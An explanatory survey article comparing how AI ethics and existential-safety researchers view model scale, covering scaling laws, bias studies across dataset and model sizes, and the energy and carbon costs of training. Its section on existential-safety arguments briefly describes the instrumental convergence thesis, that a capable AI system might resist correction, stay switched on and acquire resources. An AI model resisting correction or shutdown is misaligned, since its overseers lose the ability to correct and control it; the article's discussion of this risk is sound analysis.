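# Model scale in AI ethics and existential-safety research: two stances and the review and release norms they produced

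## Model scale and the two research communities that disagree about it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. During training, software gives the program a passage, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the program slightly to improve such predictions. It repeats this for hundreds of billions of fragments. From about 2018, developers found that results kept improving as they scaled this process up, and within a few years OpenAI, Google and others were building models hundreds of times larger than their predecessors.

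Two groups of researchers, both worried about AI's effects on people, drew opposite practical conclusions about large models. Researchers in AI ethics argued that making models ever larger causes harm in itself, through biased training data, environmental damage and the concentration of power in the few firms that can pay for it. Many researchers who fear that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe decided that they needed to work on the largest models, and joined the companies that train them (scaling labs). Both groups have since tried to shape how companies review research, document their models and decide what to release.

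### What scale measures

Scale here means the size of a model's training, which has three parts. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, into which software cuts the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training uses. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes, then for a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the compute C is roughly

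C ≈ 6ND

The six comes from counting. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, assign each parameter one multiplication and one addition per token as the text passes forward through the model. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a second pass, backward, which costs about twice as much. That makes two operations plus four. (The sum ignores attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, because it usually takes less than a tenth of the total.) GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, or 174.6 billion to be exact, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so

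C ≈ 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

Brown and colleagues used the same method to estimate that training BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model, took 5.3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 therefore took nearly 600 times as many, almost entirely because it has about 490 times as many parameters. It was trained on only 1.2 times as many tokens.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a reason to expect that the money would be well spent. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters, data or training compute. The error in question is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training: the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, from 768 parameters up to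 1.5 billion, and plotted the loss of each. When neither data nor compute held a model back, the loss followed a power law,

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the software cuts text into tokens. The exponent is what matters. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5%. The formula gives the same 16% for going from one million parameters to ten million as for going from ten billion to a hundred billion, so the gain is predictable but each further step costs ten times as much as the last. Halving the loss by this route would take about 9,000 times the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar curves for data (exponent 0.095) and for well-allocated compute (0.050), and found that a model's shape, such as whether it is deep or wide, made little difference.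 They saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, though they expected that it must eventually. GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of their largest model, was a bet that it would not bend soon.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected the 2020 study's advice to spend a tenfold increase in compute on 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. It found that the two should grow in equal proportion. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the discrepancy mainly to the 2020 study leaving embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, out of its count and looking at fairly small models.

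Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to scale. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion for its predecessor, Gopher. Chinchilla used the same compute but trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Anyone who objects to "bigger models" has to specify whether they mean parameters, text or compute, since a developer can reduce one by increasing another.

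Loss has limits as a measure too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls progress in prediction key to understanding advances in AI and wants developers to compare their losses. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the scaling lab Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

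Scale alone does not determine how fast models improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A power law with a fixed exponent would predict this acceleration only if compute had suddenly surged. Better methods may explain much of it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is about 320 times GPT-3's total. That limit includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

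### The AI ethics community

The researchers who first criticized model size itself had mostly studied systems already in use. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the AI ethics community to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology get made. The community's characteristic method is to audit deployed systems by giving them inputs that differ by, say, gender or race, and comparing the outputs. Its main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

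This community understands harm mostly as something that happens to identifiable people, especially those already badly off, as when an automated system turns down a loan applicant or a company mistreats the workers behind its product. Bristow and colleagues describe the underlying values as egalitarian or prioritarian, meaning that a loss counts for more when it falls on someone with less. The community relies on measurements of existing systems, documented cases, and social research on who is harmed. Many ethics researchers object when others attach probabilities to catastrophes that nobody has observed.

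The community's best-known case against size is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were linguists at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", had together led Google's AI ethics team, and Gebru left the company in a dispute over the paper. Bender and her colleagues raised four concerns. The first was that large models need energy and money, a burden that falls partly on people who will never benefit. The second was that the training data is too vast for anyone to know what is in it. Such data tends to carry the views of dominant groups and leaves developers with "documentation debt", meaning that the dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Third, they feared that chasing benchmark scores with ever larger models was drawing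 researchers away from work on real language understanding. The fourth concern gave the paper its title. They argued that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning, yet people read its fluent output as if someone meant it, which makes room for deception, abuse and the spread of stereotypes. They recommended that researchers weigh environmental harm and financial cost before starting, collect only as much data as they have the resources to document, think through possible failures with the people likely to suffer from them, and put more effort into approaches that do not depend on size.

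These worries relate to scale in different ways. Energy use rises with compute, and documentation gets harder as the dataset grows. The complaint about research priorities is about what the field rewards. The danger of fluent text grows as models get better. Readers can be harmed by trusting text that nobody is accountable for, whether or not the system that produced it understands anything, so this danger doesn't depend on the claim about meaning. Bender and colleagues measured size by parameters and gigabytes of text, listing models from BERT (340 million parameters, 16 gigabytes) to Google's Switch-C (1.57 trillion, 745 gigabytes). Switch-C is a sparse model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so its parameter count greatly overstates the arithmetic it needed.

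The paper's evidence includes the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The case involves a real person and a traceable error, but the system was a translator from 2017, and extending the example to larger models is an argument by analogy. The paper also acknowledges the limits of audits. Automated toxicity scores can rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it names a marginalised group, and an auditor who doesn't know which groups to check will miss the harm altogether.

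### The existential-safety researchers

The other community began with an argument about hypothetical machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent theorist, set out much of it in essays from the 2000s onward, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, restates the argument in two steps. First, people can build, perhaps fairly soon, a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. Second, unless its builders take great care over its goals, the machine may pursue something other than human welfare.

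Two theses support the second step. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for most goals. A system could therefore resist correction even if no one designed it to. Häggström, a mathematician sympathetic to this side, grants that neither thesis is a theorem but thinks both are supported well enough that ignoring them would be foolish.

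In this tradition, harm primarily means humanity losing control of its future or dying out. Bristow and colleagues call the values mainly utilitarian, because the aim is to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. On that view, even a modest probability of extinction can outweigh a great deal of present harm. Many ethics researchers distrust this kind of calculation.

Existential-safety researchers have changed what they count as evidence as their work has moved from essays into the labs' technical teams. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names experiments on AI systems as the primary source of ground truth and warns that armchair reasoning can focus on problems that never arise. It also says that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Existential-safety researchers therefore accept experiments that use today's models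 as stand-ins for later ones, as well as extrapolation from trends, both of which are less useful to an auditor of deployed products.

Scaling laws are the most important of those trends. By Anthropic's account, several of its later founders worked out these laws in 2019 and went on to lead the training of GPT-3. They inferred that if more compute reliably produces more ability, dangerous abilities are probably coming too, and someone ought to study them before they arrive. The laws predict loss, though, and don't directly predict which abilities appear at a given loss. The founders' inference led them to build large models themselves, which also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in selling models.

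Much of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Bristow and colleagues call this arguably one of the root differences, alongside the difference in values. In their account, existential-safety researchers generally expect uncontrollable systems to become possible if development continues, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible or nil for the foreseeable future. More documented cases of bias would not settle this question, because hardly anyone on the safety side denies the bias. The difference in values would also remain if the two sides agreed on the probability.

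### Where the two-camp picture fails

Bristow and colleagues describe the two camps mainly to challenge that division, and on the question of scale it doesn't hold for either camp. Many existential-safety researchers don't want larger models at all. Häggström reports a growing feeling in large parts of that community that work on making AI safe is no longer enough and that progress itself may need to be slowed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures. A number of ethics researchers attacked the letter, even though the halt to scaling it demanded was close to what the critics of size had wanted two years before. They considered the risks it cited speculative and thought it overlooked harms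 that the industry was already causing.

Support for scaling can be conditional even among those who joined the labs. Anthropic allows for a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe and the right course is not to build it.

Some ethics researchers build models, and Gebru and Mitchell ran their team inside a company that was training some of the largest in the world. Bender and colleagues praise Masakhane, a project that develops machine translation for African languages together with the people who speak them and without terabytes of data. They also allow for large models where these serve people well, as in automatic captions for deaf users, provided that developers look for ways to limit the harm from synthetic text, such as watermarks that make it detectable.

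## How larger datasets and models affect bias

Critics of scale often treat two separate claims as one, that bigger datasets contain more bias and that bigger models show more of it. Either claim could be true without the other, because a developer can train a small model on an enormous dataset or a large model on a selective one. Researchers have studied model size mostly in language models, and dataset size mostly in models that link images to text, because some of those image-text datasets are public.

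Researchers measure "bias" in several ways. Some count hateful sentences in the training data. Others record which words a model associates with different groups of people, or check whether its decision about a person changes when only the person's race does. A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

### From web users to training text

Bender and colleagues argue that web data favours dominant views because each step from internet access to the selection of training text leaves some people out. Internet users are disproportionately young and from developed countries, and a few sites supply or select much of the text. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data by following links posted on Reddit. In a 2016 Pew survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8–15% were women or girls.

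Harassment drives more people away. The paper cites research documenting cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and left up the accounts that sent them. People who set up their own spaces elsewhere may still be missing from the data, because crawlers (programs that collect pages by following links) reach sites with many links more easily. Bender and her colleagues give the example of older people whose blogs discuss age discrimination in detail but have few links to the rest of the web.

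Developers then filter the crawled pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to search Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages that resembled the ones Reddit users had linked to. Nobody measured what else this removed. For Switch-C, Google used its Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 banned words. Most of the words have to do with sex, and a few are racial slurs or white-supremacist terms. The list also includes "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, so the filter removes pages that gay people wrote for one another along with the pornography. It also removes text in which people reclaim a slur.

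Models pick up the patterns that remain in their training data. BERT, for instance, associates phrases about disabled people with negative words. Texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction unusually often. Researchers found that GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. The Reddit survey describes the site's users, who didn't necessarily write the pages they linked to. The paper gives no estimate of how much text by gay writers the word list removes. More importantly, almost none of the steps depend on the dataset's size. A crawl a thousandth as big, run in the same way, would have the same skew. The argument shows that collecting more text won't make a dataset representative, but it doesn't support the stronger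 claim that collecting more makes it worse. Gebru still makes the weaker claim. In *Deep Unlearning*, an August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, she described the internet as representing "hegemonic views" and Wikipedia as overwhelmingly Western and male.

Model size matters when social views change, because larger models cost more to retrain. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings faster and more fully, and revisited articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before these changes keeps the older framing until someone retrains it.

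### Documentation debt

Dataset size most directly affects documentation. A team can read a few thousand texts, note where each came from and record what is missing, but it can't do this for billions of pages. If the team postpones the work, the dataset keeps growing and documenting it becomes too expensive. This backlog is called documentation debt, and it builds up much as work does for software developers who leave code unexplained. As a result, when a model produces something harmful, nobody can trace the cause to particular data, and the people it harms have no one to hold to account. Bender and her colleagues want developers to budget from the start for datasheets, which are standard written accounts of where a dataset came from and what is in it.

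Researchers have since partly documented one such dataset, LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images that the nonprofit LAION released in 2021. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used AI models to go through nearly all of it. They located 277 million people in the images, discarded those too small to judge, and labelled the perceived gender and race of the remaining 200 million. The labels are rough, but human annotators also disagree about race. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two annotators scored 0.654 with each other, and the classifier scored 0.638 with them.

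The annotations also provided a measurement that the 2021 argument lacked. Men, and people the classifier labeled as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related captions. A linear formula based only on how often each gender appears alongside particular terms predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, and in Stable Diffusion, which generates images. The claim that skewed data leads to skewed models is therefore well supported, at least for gender in these two systems.

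Researchers can now use AI to answer some questions about hundreds of millions of items, so "too large to document afterwards" is too strong. But they can do this only if they have the data. LAION published only web addresses, and about 9% of the images were already gone when Girrbach and colleagues downloaded their copy in 2022. Many companies publish even less about their training data.

### Larger datasets

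LAION later released a bigger English-language collection, LAION-2B. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared it with LAION-400M by taking 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. They used software to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted at a group or aggressive, and counted a caption as hateful if that score passed 0.5. The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B.

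The rate of hateful captions is about 15% higher in the larger dataset, or about 46 more per 100,000 captions. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of 12%, which compares the bottom of one confidence interval with the top of the other. The total number of hateful captions rises much more, from roughly 1.2 million to about 8 million, because the larger dataset has more captions overall.

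The difference is statistically significant, but size may not have caused it. LAION keeps an image only if CLIP rates its caption as a close enough match, and Birhane and colleagues note that LAION lowered the required score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. They suspect that LAION drew on worse parts of Common Crawl in its rush to expand the dataset. The count also depends on what the software classifies as hateful. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants.

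In a follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared 14 CLIP models that differed in design and in which of the two LAION datasets they were trained on. They showed each model 597 photographs of faces, all with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, and had it choose the best-fitting of eight descriptions: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All but the first came from a test that OpenAI had run on the original CLIP. The table gives the percentage of men that each of three designs labelled "criminal".

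| Model (parameters) | Dataset | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (150 million) | 400M | 89 | 84 | 63 | 42 |
| | 2B | 49 | 38 | 27 | 10 |
| ViT-B-32 (151 million) | 400M | 99 | 98 | 89 | 89 |
| | 2B | 80 | 51 | 33 | 10 |
| ViT-L-14 (428 million) | 400M | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| | 2B | 77 | 71 | 61 | 29 |

With more data, the label became far more common in the largest model and less common in the two smaller ones. A press release from the Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, led with the claim that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but this happened only in the largest of the three models.

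Even for that design, the result is less clear than it looks. For Black men, "criminal" rose by 63 points on average while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" hardly changed, so one insulting label had mostly replaced another. "Human being" fell most for white women, by 56 points.

In the smaller ViT-B-32 models, the label became rarer for everyone, but the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 percentage points to 46, partly because the earlier rates were so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of labels, wording or model could easily reverse their results. They respond that they followed standard practice at every step and still found serious bias. That is a good reason not to use these models to judge faces, but it doesn't establish how bias changes with dataset size.

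Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of dataset size in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) by holding everything else about the data constant. They collected 100 billion image–text pairs, took random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion, and trained models of three sizes on each of the three datasets. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so those with the smallest dataset went through it 100 times.

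Gender associations barely changed as datasets grew. Given the labels "male" and "female" for an arbitrary photograph, the models picked "male" 83–88% of the time at every dataset size. Links between gender and occupation, such as "secretary" against "manager", didn't weaken. Accuracy for less-represented places improved. With ten times the data, one model's accuracy at identifying the country where a household photograph was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and languages that are rare online gained more than common ones. The gap in accuracy between world regions narrowed for all three model sizes, but the gap between rich and poor households narrowed clearly only for the smallest model.

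Random sampling should produce this result. A bigger sample has the same proportions as a smaller one, so a model learns the same associations from it, although the bigger sample contains more examples of anything rare. Random sampling also rules out the problem that Birhane and her colleagues suspected, because a random sample can't be of lower quality than its source. If developers use worse material to build bigger datasets, the choice of material will make those datasets more biased. Broader coverage doesn't necessarily dilute stereotypes either. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found that adapting CLIP to more languages consistently intensified them, and that one design carried English gender stereotypes into languages with no grammatical gender.

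### Larger models

Early evidence on language models was mixed, even within a single study. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's own models at eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text.

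Their main test consisted of questions that a reader can't answer without relying on a stereotype. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A score of 0 means no overall lean towards stereotypes, and 1 means that every answer follows one. Models below 22 billion parameters stayed near 0. Above that size the score rose abruptly to about 0.20, so bigger models were more biased, as the critics had said.

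The researchers then added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes, which reduced the score by 43% at 175 billion parameters. When they also had the model write out how to avoid stereotyping before it answered, the reduction was 84%, to a score of about 0.03. The instructions worked better as models grew.

A second experiment showed that this is an ability to follow instructions, whether they call for weakening or strengthening the link between gender and occupation. It measured how closely a model's choice of "his", "her" or "their" for a worker tracked the real share of women in that occupation. Without instructions, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. The largest model lowered it to about 0 when told to avoid stereotypes, mostly by choosing "their", and raised it close to 1 when told to match the employment statistics.

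The third experiment used a question about whether a law professor should admit a student, and varied only the student's race. Without instructions, the 175-billion-parameter model favoured white students by 3 percentage points. With the instruction and the written reasoning, it favoured Black students by 7. More human-feedback training shifted the result further towards Black students, so the model passed the point of equal treatment as training increased.

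Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to correct bias on request emerges at about 22 billion parameters, and saw grounds for cautious optimism. Later work disputes both the threshold and the interpretation. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges the threshold, as its title indicates. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) combined behavioural tests with an analysis of models' internal states, and found that the models neither recognised moral problems reliably nor used outside feedback effectively. In practice, an employer screening applicants may also not think to ask the model to correct for bias, and without that instruction the larger models did worse.

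### Biases that standard tests miss

All of these tests mention the group, or at least make the stereotype easy to spot. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) removed those cues. The team paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English, so one might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They gave both to a language model, in prompts that never mentioned race, and measured how likely it was to describe the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Repeating the test with unpaired tweets gave broadly the same results.

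The study tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When a prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When a prompt used African American English without mentioning race, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across all the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since their surveys began in 1933.

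The prejudice also affected decisions. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, models that could express a verdict convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. In murder cases, the death sentence rates were 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. No court decides cases this way, but an employer's software could well read an applicant's informal writing.

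Larger models understood the dialect better. They showed less prejudice when a prompt named the group, but more when only the dialect indicated it. Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the overt associations improved from −0.22 to 1.05. The covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. So feedback widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice by reducing the overt kind, with no clear evidence that it made the covert kind worse. This comparison rests on a single pair of models.

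A second method adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how readily people link a group with, for example, pleasant or unpleasant words, without asking for their opinions. Bai and colleagues turned the test into a set of prompts in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-4 looked unbiased on three standard benchmarks but still produced stereotyped associations. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes the method, these associations also help predict a model's decisions.

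The models in these two studies are now several generations old. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which looks at medical uses, ran a word-association test on somewhat newer ones. The average score over 12,000 trials was 0.38, where 0 means no stereotyped association, and race produced the highest scores. GPT-4o scored 0.45 and DeepSeek-Chat 0.47, against 0.22 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The study suggests that more capable models may learn deeper stereotypes, which is possible, but these models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. A very small model may also pair words more randomly, which would bring its score closer to zero. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the study doesn't show how the frontier models of late 2026 would score.

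Post-training can leave in place a bias that the usual tests don't detect, partly because it changes a model's behaviour through examples. If raters mark down an answer that calls Black people lazy, the model becomes less likely to give such answers to similar questions. A question that contains dialect but doesn't mention race is not very similar. Raters would also have trouble seeing anything to mark down, because "cook" is a reasonable guess at somebody's job, and the prejudice appears only when someone compares thousands of guesses for two groups of speakers.

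Hofmann and colleagues add that people are generally aware of overt racism, so they filter it out of training data, penalise it in feedback and test for it, but few do the same for dialect prejudice. Ganguli and colleagues found a similar pattern: their models relied on stereotypes less for race, gender identity and sexual orientation than for age, disability or physical appearance. They speculate that the people who tried to provoke bad answers during training had concentrated on the first three. If so, a good score on a familiar test partly reflects which biases developers have already looked for.

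### Scale, curation and post-training compared

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) made the widest comparison of model size, dataset size and curation in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, which covers 194 image models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They define bias as reliance on misleading cues, which is narrower than social prejudice. In one test, models identify hair colour, which correlates with gender in the photographs. In another, models must tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, may be misleading. Each model's score is its accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

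Parameter count correlated well with ordinary accuracy (0.68), less well with the hair-colour score (0.48), and hardly at all with the car score (0.05). The correlations for dataset size were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher on ordinary accuracy and 4.2 points lower on the car score, though they did better on it about as often as they did worse.

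Curation made a bigger difference. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the cars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation. The two averages cover different sets of models, so part of the gap may have other causes, but models trained on curated datasets also tended to do better than others of the same design.

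Curation can also do harm, as the list of 400 banned words suggested. Wang and colleagues trained models on only the image-text pairs that CLIP scored as good matches. Compared with models trained on an equally large unfiltered sample, these models did better on standard Western benchmarks and worse on images from other cultures. Adding material worked better. Seven languages, including Telugu and Swahili, together made up 0.8% of the data, and raising each to 1% improved results in those languages with little loss in the others. This is close to what Bender and her colleagues had recommended, which was to choose what to include instead of mainly removing material.

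For image models, the choice of data affects bias more, and more consistently, than dataset size or model size does. For language models, post-training has the largest measured effect on overt bias, but nobody has shown that it reduces covert bias much. Adding parameters makes a model easier to correct but, in several tests, more biased when no one corrects it. The ranking for language models is tentative because none of these studies separately varies the training text, the number of parameters and the post-training of one language model. The companies that train the largest models are best placed to run that experiment because they have the data.

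## The energy and money that large models need, and who can pay

The first objection that Bender and colleagues raised to large models was that they cost too much energy and money. For GPT-3, enough is public to work out both from the training compute. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a paper from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, did the energy part with figures that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, and each managed 24.6 trillion operations a second on this job. The 3.14 × 10²³ operations of training therefore took

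3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (24.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.28 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 3.55 million chip-hours. Each chip, with its share of the server around it, drew 330 watts, which makes 1,170 megawatt-hours (MWh). Cooling and other overhead added 10%, for a total of 1,287 MWh. At the US average of 0.429 kg of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 552 tonnes, about as much as three round trips of a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. (CO₂e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, counts other greenhouse gases by the amount of CO₂ that would warm the climate equally.)

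Scale determines only the first number in that calculation. The others depend on the chip, the data centre and the local grid. Patterson and colleagues found that carbon per kilowatt-hour varied five- to tenfold between data centres, even within one country and one company. Training energy also depends on the model's design. GShard-600B, a Google translation model, has 619 billion parameters but uses only 0.25% of them for each token, and its training took 24 MWh. GPT-3 has less than a third as many parameters but took more than 50 times as much energy to train, though the two models do different jobs.

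### The 284-tonne estimate

Two years earlier, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) had drawn the field's attention to energy with a much-quoted number. The researchers ran several language models on their own machines for up to a day, recorded the power draw, and multiplied it by the training times that the models' developers had reported. Most of the results were modest. Training the larger version of the Transformer, a translation model with 213 million parameters, emitted an estimated 192 pounds of CO₂e, about a tenth of the emissions from one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco.

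The exception was a neural architecture search, in which software tries out thousands of model designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to find a design called the Evolved Transformer, and reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step cost as much as a step of training the larger Transformer on eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. On that hardware 300,000 steps took 84 hours, so the search would have taken 274,120 hours. Multiplying by the power of the eight-chip machine and by 1.58, the average overhead of data centres, gives

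274,120 h × 1.515 kW × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kWh

At the average US emissions rate, that is 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

Some of Patterson's co-authors had run the search and knew that it hadn't worked this way. To save money, they had tested designs on a smaller version of the Transformer, which made each step 2.3 times cheaper, and had processed an eighth as much text per step. Together these differences cut the estimate by a factor of 18.7. Google had also run the search on its own TPU v2 chips, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per watt, in a data centre with less overhead.

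| | Strubell and colleagues' estimate | Corrected, in an average US data centre | As Google ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained at each step | Full-size | Small stand-in | Small stand-in |
| Chip | Nvidia P100 | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2 |
| Chip-hours | 2.19 million | 0.12 million | 0.03 million |
| Overhead factor | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| CO₂e | 284 t | 15.2 t | 3.2 t |

The final figure is 88 times lower than the first, but only a factor of 18.7 corrects a mistake. Strubell and colleagues were estimating what the search would emit in an average data centre, and the correct figure for that is 15.2 tonnes. The remaining difference comes from Google having better chips and buildings than average.

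Patterson and colleagues concede that the original paper had scattered the relevant details over several sections. More importantly, Google had not disclosed how much power its TPU chip drew. Strubell and colleagues' table therefore gives no emissions for the search, although it lists 32,623 TPU hours, almost exactly what Google later reported. With the power figure, they could have come close to the right answer. Both groups asked researchers to publish what their training runs consume, and some laws now require developers to disclose energy use.

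Newspapers also wrongly reported the emissions from the search as those from training one model. Developers run such a search once for a type of problem and then reuse the design. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in training one Google chatbot, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

Even if the 2019 paper's disputed figure of 284 tonnes was 88 times too high, the concern about emissions was not exaggerated to the same degree. GPT-3's one training run, a year later, emitted nearly twice that amount. Strubell and colleagues also had better evidence than this figure, their most famous. In the logs of a language-analysis model that Strubell had helped develop, they found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, totalling 27 years of chip time. Training that model once took 120 hours, so developing it took about 2,000 times as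 much computing as a single training run. The ratio must be far smaller for the largest models, because nobody can afford thousands of full-size attempts. Still, figures such as GPT-3's 552 tonnes leave out the experiments and the manufacture of the chips.

### A year of prompts

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines behind Google's Gemini app and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours, other processors and memory for 0.06, and idle standby machines and building overhead for 0.02 each. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, would have given 0.10. Measurements from outside the large companies tend to be higher.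 Researchers who measured BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, got 4 watt-hours per prompt, partly because they ran prompts one at a time, while Google runs many together.

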